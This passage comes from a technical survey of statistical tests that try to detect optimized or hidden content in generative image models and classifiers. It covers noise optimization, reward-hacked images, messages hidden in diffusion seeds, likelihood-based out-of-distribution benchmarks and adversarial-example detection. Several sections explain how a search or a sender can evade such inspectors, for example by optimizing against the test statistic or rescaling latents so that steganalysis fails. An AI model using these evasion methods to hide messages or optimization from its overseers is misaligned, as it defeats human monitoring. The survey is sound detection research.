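   p₁ = min{2·exp(−mM₁²/2k), 1}
   p₂ = min{2·exp(−m·max(√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m), 0)²/2), 1}
5. Shuffle the coordinates at random and repeat, for 100 shuffles in all. P(z) is the smallest of the 200 bounds.

The 2024 version of the paper prints "max" instead of the outer "min" in both formulas. This must be a mistake, because with "max" the result could never fall below 1, yet the paper reports values near zero. The formula should cap the bound at 1, since no probability can exceed 1. The paper also states at one point that a vector is atypical if both probabilities are low, whereas the indicator requires only one low value. The indicator is right, because the all-zero vector has a perfect mean and only its covariance shows that it is atypical.

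With k = 2, an alarm set at P(z) < 0.01 has a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.25%. Taking the smallest of 200 bounds would normally cause many more false alarms, but these bounds are loose enough to compensate. An ordinary vector gets a p₁ below 0.01 only once in 40,000 shuffles, and a p₂ that low far more rarely.

The looseness makes the indicator less sensitive. If an optimizer only stretches the noise, it can move the length about six standard deviations from its typical value before P(z) drops below 0.01. The indicator is better at detecting when all coordinates shift in the same direction. In a seed with 16,384 coordinates, it detects a shift of about 0.03 per coordinate, which is far too small to change the length noticeably.

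Another drawback of shuffling is that it destroys any pattern in the order of the coordinates. Tang and colleagues shuffle because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in any order. But suppose someone sorts the coordinates of an ordinary seed from smallest to largest, producing a smooth ramp that would virtually never arise by chance. Randomly shuffling the sorted seed gives the same distribution of results as shuffling the original, so P(z) can't distinguish the two.

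### Black ducks that turned white

To provoke the second kind of reward hacking, Tang and colleagues used rewards that conflicted with the prompt. They asked for a black animal, chosen at random from a list, and rewarded brightness, the average value of all pixels. In a second version, they asked for a white animal and rewarded darkness. Averaged over 1,000 random seeds, P(z) and two measures of how well the picture matched the prompt fell as the search went on. In one run with the prompt "black duck", the duck had turned blue and P(z) was close to zero after about 20 steps, and the duck was white after 50.

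Tang and colleagues also built two bad seeds by hand. The all-zero vector produced a picture with nothing recognizable in it, and a vector made of four copies of the same quarter produced a poor picture. They report that P(z) was low for both. The second result is a little surprising, because random shuffles scatter the copies and leave only a weak signal. A fixed order that lined up the copies would make the repetition obvious.

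When the search optimized the Aesthetic Score, or either of two other rewards trained on human preferences, P(z) fell much more slowly. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the Aesthetic Score penalizing strange pictures, which makes the search less likely to leave the distribution. This suggests that brightness is an unusually easy case for a detector. A search for brighter pictures probably shifts the mean of the noise, which P(z) measures directly. The aesthetic search also achieved a large gain, but it disturbed these statistics much less.

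The evidence consists of average curves and individual examples, which show that P(z) and picture quality decline together but don't measure what share of optimized seeds a test would catch at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### When the test becomes a penalty

Tang and colleagues then put the test into the objective. The search now maximizes

reward + γ · E[log p₁ + log p₂],

where E is the average over random shuffles and γ sets the weight of the penalty. This makes it a detector-aware optimizer, meaning one that includes the test's own statistic in what it optimizes, although the purpose was to get better pictures and not to hide anything.

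With the penalty, brightness rose slightly more slowly, and the animals kept their colour much better at the same level of reward. In the aesthetic runs, the penalty had no significant effect on the speed of the search, but it kept P(z) stable, and two other rewards that the search was not optimizing stopped falling. The score of 8.59 comes from these penalized runs, so the search went far beyond what 300 random draws had achieved while P(z), which was supposed to reveal the search, stayed stable.

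This is a success for someone who wants good pictures, but it also means that an inspector can learn little from a stable P(z) about whether anyone optimized the noise, at least if the optimizer could have known about the test.

### Ordinary noise and unusual pictures

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach of constraining noise. They argue that two inputs that are close in noise space don't necessarily produce similar images, and they show examples in which a tiny change to the noise gives a very different image.

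Their proof uses a toy process in which each step multiplies the current value by a number θ greater than 1 and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². If two starting points differ by Δ, the KL divergence between the two distributions of outputs after many steps is close to

(θ² − 1)Δ²/(2σ²).

A large enough θ makes the divergence arbitrarily large, however small Δ is. But for any fixed θ, the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting points come together. The proof therefore rules out a single bound that works for every model, but not a bound for a particular model.

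The proposition also isn't quite about typicality. Zhai and colleagues describe the earlier method as limiting the size of noise updates, but its penalty constrains the noise's mean and covariance, not its distance from the starting point. Two independent seeds with 16,384 coordinates are both typical, yet they are about 181 apart, which is further than either is from the origin.

MIRA's experiments are a stronger argument. MIRA ran Direct Noise Optimization with its noise penalty switched on and compared the resulting pictures with 900 ordinary ones from the same model. The distance between the two sets, measured by CMMD, was 0.281, compared with 0.063 for MIRA's own method, which penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. When rewarded for darkness, Direct Noise Optimization produced almost completely black pictures without the requested white cat. When rewarded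 for aesthetics, it reached an average score of 9.04, yet GPT-4o preferred its pictures to unoptimized ones only 42% of the time. In a study with 100 volunteers, MIRA's pictures won about 80% of comparisons with those from Direct Noise Optimization.

Part of this gap may reflect how hard each method optimizes. MIRA raised the Aesthetic Score only from 5.37 to 5.65, while picking the best of 50 random pictures reached 6.11. A method that gains so little reward is unlikely to drift far. The noise in the penalized runs may also no longer have been typical, because a penalty only discourages drift and a strong enough reward can outweigh it.

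If a picture is very unusual for its prompt, its seed is also unusual, in the sense that it belongs to an improbable set of seeds. The probability that the model draws a white duck for "black duck" is the probability of the set of seeds that produce one. An inspector could therefore test a seed by running the generator on it and testing the picture. The MIRA experiments suggest that simple statistics such as means and covariances describe these sets of seeds badly. But testing the picture requires a statistic that recognizes ducks and colours, so the result depends on how good that statistic is.

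### Patterns in space and frequency

Later work adds statistics that depend on the order of the coordinates. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, apply noise optimization to video world models, which predict what a car's or robot's cameras will see after it takes certain actions. They search for noise that makes the model show a rare but plausible accident, such as a collision or a spill. A second model watches the video, answers whether the accident occurred, and supplies the gradient. The driving model has 921,600 noise coordinates, and Seo and colleagues found that keeping the length normal was not enough there. They penalize three kinds of deviation:

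- **Length.** The penalty is the squared difference between the vector's length and √D, where D is the number of coordinates. If the length is off by more than 3, about four standard deviations, the program rescales the vector.
- **Isotropy.** As in the test of Tang and colleagues, the program shuffles the coordinates, cuts them into short subvectors and compares their covariance with the identity matrix. For ordinary noise the average penalty is (k + 1)/m, which is tiny when there are many more subvectors than coordinates in each.
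- **Spectral whiteness.** A Fourier transform splits the noise into spatial frequencies, from broad smooth variation to fine detail. Ordinary noise has the same expected power at every frequency, so the penalty is the variance of the average power across frequency bands.

The third statistic measures average power in each frequency band, so it can detect patterns in the order of a seed's values, which the first two statistics miss. A sorted seed, for example, has most of its power at low frequencies, and the test would flag it. Under the reference distribution, a band with 1,000 coefficients has an average power within a few percent of 1, so even a moderate excess stands out.

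To test whether the penalties keep the videos plausible, Seo and colleagues used a simulated car whose steering reverses at random 20% of the time. Because they knew the true dynamics, they could work out which of 5,000 combinations of starting position and steering commands could end in a crash. The penalized search found most of the possible crashes and rarely produced impossible ones, which appeared often without the penalties. On the driving model, videos generated without the penalties were lower in quality and matched the requested event less well.

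The search succeeded despite the penalties. On robot tasks that had actually ended in failure, the steered model showed the failure 94% of the time, compared with 54% without steering. An inspector who relied on the same three statistics would be unlikely to notice the steering, because the search keeps all three near their normal values.

Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, go further and force the noise to have the right statistics. They point out that length penalties don't depend on the order of the numbers in the latent. In their example, the letter A is visible in the noise, and rescaling such a vector gives it a normal length without removing the letter.

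The method applies a Fourier transform to the 65,536 coordinates of a latent for FLUX, a text-to-image model, and divides the resulting 32,768 complex numbers into groups of 16 neighbouring frequencies. In every group, the magnitudes must add up to 14.2 and their squares to 16, which are the average sums for Gaussian noise. This gives 4,096 conditions. At each step of the search, the method replaces the gradient and the latent with the nearest vectors that meet these conditions.

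Under these restrictions, the reward, Aesthetic Score, still rose from 5.99 to 8.91 in 200 steps, while penalty-based methods reached at most 7.13. PickScore, a separate predictor of human preference that the search did not optimize, stayed at 0.22. A search can evidently satisfy thousands of conditions on the noise and still choose among a huge number of pictures. Hwang and Sung attribute the search's greater speed to the conditions, which steer each step towards changes that look like noise.

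These latents can still be detected because they are too regular. In ordinary noise, the sum of squares in a group of 16 has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4. Immediately after the projection, the sum is exactly 16 in all 2,048 groups, and the length of the whole vector is exactly 256. An inspector who checked the spread of the group sums could tell from a single latent that it was not an ordinary draw. Hwang and Sung were not trying to fool inspectors, but someone who was could draw each group's sum from the correct distribution instead of fixing it at the average.

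### Messages hidden in the seed

Excessive regularity also made it possible to detect a method for hiding messages in generated pictures, as Levecque, Noirault and colleagues (2025) showed in *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix*. In this method, by Hu and colleagues, the sender writes the message into the seed, generates a picture from the seed and sends the picture. The receiver runs the generator backwards to recover the seed and reads the message.

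The scheme turns a message of 16,384 bits into an array M of +1s and −1s with the same shape as a Stable Diffusion latent. It then computes

X = Q · M · Qᵀ,

where Q is a secret matrix that works as a rotation. The result looks like Gaussian noise to anyone without the key, and detectors that examine the pictures fail to notice anything. But a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. The squares of 16,384 entries that are all +1 or −1 add up to 16,384, so every message has a length of exactly 128.

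Ordinary latents also have lengths near 128, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so a test that flags only unusual lengths would pass every message. The latents that carry messages all have a length of exactly 128, which an ordinary draw essentially never has. An inspector with direct access to the latent would need only one example to detect this, but an outside inspector has only the picture.

Levecque and colleagues generated 20,000 ordinary pictures and 20,000 carrying messages from the same prompts, then ran the generator backwards on each picture to estimate its latent. They modelled the lengths of the latents in each group as a bell curve, with the same mean for both groups but different variances, and classified each picture or batch by which curve fitted better. Every batch came entirely from one group. The error rate is the average of the false-alarm rate and the share of message-carrying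 samples the test missed, so guessing gives 50%.

| Diffusion steps | Error on one picture | Error on batches of 10 | Error on batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.4% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| 50 | 46.4% | 40.9% | 30.0% |

The test is nearly useless on one picture and still weak on 100. It worked about equally well without knowledge of the prompt, which an outside inspector usually wouldn't have.

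The sender can easily defeat the test by drawing a random length from the correct distribution for each message and rescaling the latent to match. When Levecque and colleagues did this, the test's error rate went back to about 50% at every batch size. The receiver recovered about 97.5% of the bits correctly with or without rescaling, because the message depends only on the signs of the recovered numbers, and rescaling doesn't change them.

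Levecque and colleagues conclude that messages and ordinary seeds now have identical distributions. This is true of the overall length but may not be true of other properties. A Stable Diffusion latent consists of four layers of 64 × 64 numbers. If Q multiplies each layer separately, as the formula seems to imply, all four layers have exactly the same length even after the correction. In ordinary noise, each layer's length varies independently. An inspector with the exact latent could quickly check whether the lengths match, but errors in the backward run might hide the match from an inspector who has only the picture.

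### What is lost in running the generator backwards

Without those errors, the original scheme would have been trivial to detect. They arise partly because of how the inspector recovers a latent, which is by reversing the denoising process and adding back at each step the noise that the model predicts it would have removed. Each backward step only approximately undoes the forward step. The approximation improves with more diffusion steps, which is why the error rates are lower with 50 steps than with 20. Compressing the picture before sending it adds more error, as does guessing the wrong prompt or sampler settings.

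In the simplest model of this process, the recovered length is the true length plus a random error with variance σ². The variance should then be ½ + σ² for ordinary pictures and σ² for messages. With 20 steps, Levecque and colleagues measured 5.50 for ordinary pictures and 4.91 for messages. The difference is close to the expected ½, so the signal is still present. But the errors add a variance of about 5, ten times the natural variation that the test is meant to detect. Without these errors, only the ordinary pictures would vary in length, but with them, the variance for ordinary pictures is only 12% higher than for messages.

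Those two variances alone predict the error rates in the table fairly well, giving 48.6% for a single picture and about 34.5% for a batch of 100. By the same calculation, a detector would need about 2,000 pictures per batch, all from the same sender, to catch 90% of message-carrying batches at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The backward run also biases the recovered lengths, which averaged 122.5 instead of 128 for both ordinary pictures and messages. This did no harm here, because Levecque and colleagues estimated the mean from 1,000 pictures of each kind. But an inspector who used the exact Gaussian reference and flagged any recovered length more than three standard deviations from 128 would flag more than 90% of ordinary pictures. The inspector needs a reference built from ordinary pictures put through the same backward process with the same settings. Only someone who can see the noise itself,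 such as the company that runs the generator, can use the exact reference.

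## Benchmarks with natural shifts in the data

An inspector who has only a collection of ordinary photographs has to learn the reference distribution by fitting a generative model to them. The inspector can still control the false-alarm rate by setting the threshold on ordinary images that the model never saw. The detection rate is less certain, because the test also depends on the model's density in regions without training images, where training does not fix it.

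Researchers usually evaluate typicality tests by fitting the model to one public dataset and then giving it images from another. The shift between the datasets is natural because nobody searched for images that would fool the model.

### House numbers with a higher likelihood than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size, which should look like a draw from a standard Gaussian. Its log-density is

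log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|,

where the second part, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around x.

New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and SVHN house numbers only 2.39. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average house number had a log-density about 3,300 bits higher than the average photograph. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension. A Glow trained on SVHN instead did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. The same paradox appeared in a PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which decodes images from a smaller latent vector. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged.

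Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap with a second-order approximation. If the training data and the foreign data have the same mean x₀ and covariances Σ_p and Σ_q, the foreign data's advantage in average log-likelihood is about

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p)].

In a simplified Glow with a constant volume term, the log-density curves downwards away from x₀, so data with less variance around x₀ has a higher log-density on average. House numbers have nearly the same mean as CIFAR-10 photographs and less variance in all three colour channels. The formula therefore predicts the paradox whatever parameters this simplified model learns. It also predicts that reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood, and making the images greyer did raise it for both datasets.

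### The typicality test on a learned density

A year later, Nalisnick and colleagues tried their typicality test on the same three kinds of model. The test flags a batch if its average negative log-probability is too far above or below the model's entropy. They set the threshold using 50 batches drawn from 5,000 ordinary images that were not used in training. The threshold is the 99th percentile of only 50 values, which is close to the largest value, so it is rather noisy. Actual false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 5%. The table gives some of the detection rates. FashionMNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, MNIST contains handwritten digits, NotMNIST contains letters, and ImageNet contains varied photographs.

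| Model and training data | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

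For the CIFAR-10 model, the typicality test had a false-alarm rate of 1% at every batch size, so in 2019 it was a real advance on a likelihood threshold that would have passed every house number. But its success depended heavily on the model. With the VAE, the test flagged nearly every pair of NotMNIST letters. The PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost the same distribution of likelihoods, and at 25 images per batch the test flagged ordinary clothing more often than letters (5% against 1%).

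A t-test comparing the average log-likelihoods of the batch and the training data did about as well, flagging 44% of the pairs of house-number images. This makes sense because the typicality test also compares two averages. Both tests miss images from another dataset if their average log-likelihood matches that of the training data.

The typicality test failed for a Glow model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The average log-likelihood of CIFAR images was even closer to the entropy estimate than that of new faces, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR images without also flagging faces. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with different classes. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the known exception to their guarantee is the reverse case,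 where the foreign data's typical set lies inside the reference's. A simpler explanation is that the average log-likelihoods of the two datasets nearly coincide, since a 20% detection rate at that batch size implies a difference of roughly a seventh of a standard deviation.

### A length test on latents that are not Gaussian

A seemingly easier test for a flow is to check whether the length of the vector z is near √d, as with a generator's seed, since z should be Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this annulus test on the Glow trained on clothing. It flagged 96% of the pairs of NotMNIST letters, far more than the typicality test did, but none of the MNIST batches, whatever their size. On the CIFAR-10 model, it caught only 35% of the batches of 25 house numbers.

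They suggest two reasons. Training a flow doesn't guarantee that the vectors it computes from real images are exactly Gaussian, and the length of z leaves out the volume term. The 2018 experiments support the second reason. The Gaussian part of the log-density was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, as hoped, and the volume term produced the paradox.

Seven years later, the length test is no more dependable. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compared several scores using another flow, ResFlow. These are AUROCs for single images, with the training data named first:

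| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Likelihood with complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Distance of latent length from √d | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Distance from entropy | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The length test now works on house numbers, where it failed with Glow. But with a model trained on digits, nearly every picture of clothing has a more typical length than nearly every digit. A length test on learned latents can be wrong about how long ordinary latents are. That can't happen with a true Gaussian seed, though the test can still be insensitive.

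### Why foreign images get high likelihoods

Kim and Yoon start from an identity that separates two causes of the paradox. For ordinary data P, foreign data Q and a model p,

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

If the foreign data has much lower entropy than the ordinary data, H(Q) − H(P) is a large negative number and can make the whole difference negative, even if the model fits the ordinary data well. This explanation is consistent with house numbers being simpler than photographs of animals. But if a perfect model gave house numbers zero probability, KL(Q‖p) would be infinite and the paradox would disappear. The entropy explanation therefore requires either some overlap between the two distributions or a model that wrongly assigns density to the foreign data.

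Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) think it extremely plausible that the real distributions don't overlap. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, they ask how a model can give house numbers a high density but never generate one, and answer that the density forms a very thin spike. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts almost all its probability on a flat sheet with width σ = 1 and thickness ε, and a tiny share δ on a distant rod with length σ and thickness ε. The density is higher at the centre of the rod than at the centre of the sheet whenever ε < σδ. If δ is one in a million and ε is one in ten million, the rod's density is ten times higher, though the model would produce a point there only once in a million draws.

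A thin spike extends in few directions, so Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model spreads its density around an image. They flag an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local dimension is low. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.06 to 0.94, and a diffusion model improved by the same amount, from the same starting score. On CelebA the scores were only about 0.65.

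These figures somewhat overstate how well the test would work in practice. The test has two thresholds, and the AUROC uses the pair that catches the most foreign images at each false-alarm rate. An inspector with no foreign images couldn't choose that pair in advance.

Kamkari and colleagues reject Zhang and colleagues' view that poor model fit causes the paradox, because models also assign lower likelihoods to their own samples than to images from outside the training distribution. The disagreement seems to be partly about wording, since a density spike at images that never occur is itself an error in the model.

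### Compressors, white noise and ensembles

The complexity correction by Serrà and colleagues is a version of the randomness-deficiency test that uses an image compressor such as PNG, with a learned density as the reference. It works on many of the paradoxical pairs, but it assumes that foreign images are simpler than the training images. Kamkari and colleagues found that the correction made an easy case worse. With a flow trained on house numbers, it lowered the AUROC on CelebA faces from 0.996 to 0.639. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, this problem occurred with digits but not with house numbers, so the damage depends on the flow and the data.

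Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, look instead for structure that the model failed to predict. Their white-noise test goes through the image pixel by pixel and subtracts from each value the model's prediction from the earlier ones. For ordinary images, the remainders, scaled to unit variance, should be uncorrelated. The test statistic is

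Q = d · Σ ρ̂ₗ²,

where d is the number of values, ρ̂ₗ is the correlation between remainders l places apart, and the sum runs over a chosen set of distances. With 3,072 values, a correlation of 0.1 at one distance contributes about 31, where chance alone would contribute about 1. For images, Wang and colleagues use only vertical distances, because the other correlations mostly add noise.

The test can catch samples that a length test passes. In the paper's example, the first two remainders form a point on a circle of radius √2, and that pair repeats to the end. The squared length is exactly d, but the correlation between remainders two positions apart reveals the repetition. The regularity is in the order of the values, as in the coin sequence that has a tail at every tenth flip.

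With a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on single images of house numbers was 0.16 for likelihood, 0.69 for a two-sided likelihood test and 0.83 for the white-noise test. The two-sided test resembles the typicality test with a batch size of one, but it did far worse than the batch results suggest. No test was best in every case. With a model trained on a small version of ImageNet, the two-sided test reached 0.93 on house numbers and the white-noise test only 0.62.

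Wang and colleagues also replaced the neural network with a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. Its likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.02 on house numbers, so the paradox doesn't require a deep network. The white-noise test on the same Gaussian reached 0.95 on house numbers and at least 0.90 on five of the six pairs. A model that captures only linear correlations between pixels can nearly solve these benchmarks, so a high score on them is little evidence that a detector recognizes what is in a picture.

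To check this, Wang and colleagues built a harder benchmark from CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-100 classes that contain no vehicles and no animals except insects. Both datasets come from the same collection of web images, so their textures are similar and they differ mainly in subject. Tests with the PixelCNN++ or the Gaussian scored at most 0.61. The white-noise test, applied to what a VAE had failed to reconstruct, scored 0.84, but it lost its advantage on synthetic images with subtler differences. Wang and colleagues conclude that it may be best to design tests for particular problems, using prior knowledge about the likely outliers.

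Another repair tests typicality against an ensemble of learned densities, to try to cancel the errors in each one. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, used synthetic data from 20 well-separated Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, so they knew the true typical set. They trained five models with exactly the right form, but each used only about 12 of its 20 clusters to fit the data and stretched some of them across empty space. Each model's typical set contained at least 93% of the true samples, but only 34% to 43% of a model's own samples were typical of the true distribution. Maximum-likelihood training penalizes a model much more heavily for missing real data than for covering empty space, but a detector needs the model to be right in the empty space.

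The five models made different mistakes. When Laine and Tomlin kept only the samples that were typical under all five, 94.8% of those were typical under the true distribution. They report that the combined test also accepts 96.6% of true samples, but it can't accept more than the strictest single model, which accepts 93.2%. The false-alarm rate must therefore be at least 6.8%. A larger concern is that the errors of image models may not differ enough for this method to work. House numbers had almost the same advantage under all five Glows, and intersecting five typical sets with the same error would leave the error in place.

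### Flows and diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

Newer generative models have the same problem. A diffusion model can compute exact likelihoods, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that these likelihoods share the weakness of other likelihood scores. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and Svendsen (2026) found the paradox in flows for speech synthesis while trying to detect mispronounced sounds. They got better results from the velocities with which the flow moves a sample than from the sample's likelihood.

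Researchers still use modified forms of typicality. *LACToS* (2026) applies it to small regions of an image to find local anomalies. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a ratio between the slope and the curvature of the log-density. This ratio is consistent on ordinary data and deviates on foreign data, so an inspector can use it without computing a likelihood.

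The most common score for diffusion models is reconstruction error. The inspector adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that this score can also invert. Suppose ordinary data lies on two parallel sheets and foreign data lies halfway between them. When the noise is strong enough to hide which sheet a point came from, the model's best guess is the average of the two. The foreign data lies at that average, so the model reconstructs it better than ordinary data.

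In this example the model's uncertainty still points from one sheet to the other. DUO therefore also nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and measures how strongly a layer inside the network responds. It chooses the layer without using foreign images, by finding which one best separates ordinary images from rotated and flipped copies. This method relies on an assumption about what foreign images are like.

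Javid and colleagues compared detectors on twelve pairs made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The average AUROC was 0.584 for diffusion likelihood, 0.701 for the 2019 typicality test, 0.838 for *EigenScore* (2025) and 0.897 for DUO. *EigenScore* measures a diffusion model's uncertainty about the clean image. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the typicality test scored 0.558 and DUO scored 0.876. DUO was close to guessing, at 0.544, when the ordinary data was CIFAR-100 and the foreign data was faces. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch about 30% of foreign images at a 1% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.70 would catch about 6%.

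Kim and Yoon's results warn that a likelihood-based detector may succeed because of another component. Their method uses a separate network pretrained on ImageNet to measure an image's similarity to stored training images, adds more noise to less similar images, and then computes the flow's likelihood. This raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.03 to 0.99. When they gave the flow only the noise, without the image, the AUROC was still 0.99. The similarity score alone, with no flow, did at least as well. The detection therefore came from the pretrained network, and the likelihood mainly reflected how much noise had been added.

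### When the held-out class is not unusual

A dataset's own classes can serve as a less artificial benchmark. The researcher trains on nine of ten classes, treats the tenth as anomalous, and repeats this for every class. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) shows that the results can be close to meaningless. On CIFAR-10 pixels, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 43% of cases, meaning the supposedly anomalous class looked more normal than the normal classes. With VAE latents, this happened in half the cases. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, both rates were the same, and a third or more of the results were within 0.05 of chance. On Fashion-MNIST pixels, the rate was only 3%.

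Reversing the score wouldn't help, because the right direction depends on which class is the anomaly, and an inspector wouldn't know that. This happens because the classes overlap. Ascárate and colleagues measured what share of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to other classes. It was 24% for Fashion-MNIST pixels and 76% for CIFAR-10 pixels, compared with about 90% for ten completely mixed classes. If aeroplanes are scattered among the other classes in pixel space, a measure of distance from those classes can't be expected to single them out.

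Their detectors used nearest neighbours, local density and random partitions, so the finding is more about the benchmark than about likelihood-based typicality tests. They also argue that a better detector wouldn't fix the benchmark, which seems too strong. Their overlap measure depends on the representation, so the benchmark would pass if the features separated the classes cleanly. But then the choice of features would determine what counts as unusual.

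### From detecting a difference to detecting a search

A natural shift does not come from optimizing an objective. Nobody selected the house-number images for a high score, so a test that flags them has detected a difference between two sources of images. Wang and colleagues' linear test suggests that much of this difference is in the correlations between nearby pixels. Lowering an image's contrast, which involves no search either, also changes its likelihood.

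A typicality test can also miss optimization. Suppose someone repeatedly draws 16 CIFAR-10 photographs and keeps the one that a classifier most confidently labels as a ship. Every kept image is a real photograph from the reference distribution. An inspector who knew the score could tell from a small batch that the images had been selected, but a typicality test would detect this only if the classifier's confidence happened to correlate with the image's likelihood. The same test flags every batch of ten house-number images, even though nobody optimized them.

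Benchmark failures are weak evidence too, because a test that can't tell CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 might still catch an attack that leaves unusual noise in the pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues noted in 2018 that they were studying common datasets, not inputs built to attack a particular model. Unlike a fixed dataset of house-number images, an attacker can respond to the inspector's choice of statistic.

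A benchmark for detecting search would need images from one source, processed in the same way, with some selected or altered to raise a known score by a known number of bits. For the altered images, it would also need controls with random changes of the same size. If a detector flags the controls as often as the images altered to raise the score, it is responding to alteration in general rather than to search.

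## Attacks on image classifiers

Adversarial examples are the most direct test of whether a statistic can reveal optimization. Unlike the benchmarks with natural shifts, they come from a search that uses a known score, and they can be compared with the untouched originals. To make one, an attacker usually follows the gradient of the classifier's error and keeps every colour value within a fixed distance of the original. A limit of 4/255, for instance, allows changes of up to 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Most images have an adversarial example nearby, so researchers can make thousands of them, and they know exactly which images they optimized.

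### Comparing a batch with ordinary images

A two-sample test compares a suspicious batch with a reference set of ordinary images and asks whether both could come from the same distribution. It needs no model of the density, so it avoids the fitting errors that spoiled many tests on natural shifts. The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two images, such as the Gaussian kernel

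k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/w²),

which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images much further apart than the chosen width w. The discrepancy is then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are reference images, y and y′ come from the batch, and E is the average over pairs. With a Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Estimates from a few images vary by chance, however, so the test needs a threshold.

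A permutation test sets the threshold using the images. The inspector pools the reference images and the batch, randomly splits the pool into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the MMD. After 100 shuffles, the inspector flags the batch if its original MMD exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. If the batch is ordinary, the original split is equivalent to another random split, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This holds for any image distribution and any kernel, though an unsuitable kernel lowers the detection rate. However, 100 shuffles cannot give a false-alarm rate much below 1%, because an ordinary batch has a 1 in 101 chance of producing the largest value.

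Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tried the MMD on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, using random resampling to set the detection threshold. They called an attack confidently detected only if all 200 repetitions of the test flagged it. For most attacks, 50 adversarial inputs were enough. On digits, detecting a one-step gradient attack took 50 images, and detecting an attack that changed about 20 pixels per image took 100. An attack that changed about one pixel per image to fool a decision tree went undetected even with 500 images.

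They argued that adversarial examples must be distributed differently from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would get them right. This claim is too strong, since a classifier with 99% accuracy gets 1% of ordinary inputs wrong. The distributions will usually differ, but perhaps mainly in how often they produce images the classifier gets wrong, which a kernel on pixels doesn't measure.

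Harmless changes to the digits also raised the statistic. The MMD between training digits and unmodified test digits was 0.105. The one-step attack raised it to 0.603, while mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306. Blurring them raised it to 1.021, more than any attack did. The one-step attack was also very coarse by later standards, as it changed pixels by up to 27.5% of the brightness range, or about 70 steps out of 255.

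### Spread and instability

Newer work compares features, the activations in a late layer of the classifier, instead of pixels. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that an MMD test on features caught 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. This drop matters because stopping an attack early requires detecting it from fewer than 100 adversarial images. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the MMD's focus on averages and propose two other statistics.

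The first, variance discrepancy (VD), measures how spread out each group is. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread V is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images in the group, and

VD = (V_reference − V_batch)².

Because of the square, VD flags batches that are too uniform or too varied, as a typicality test should.

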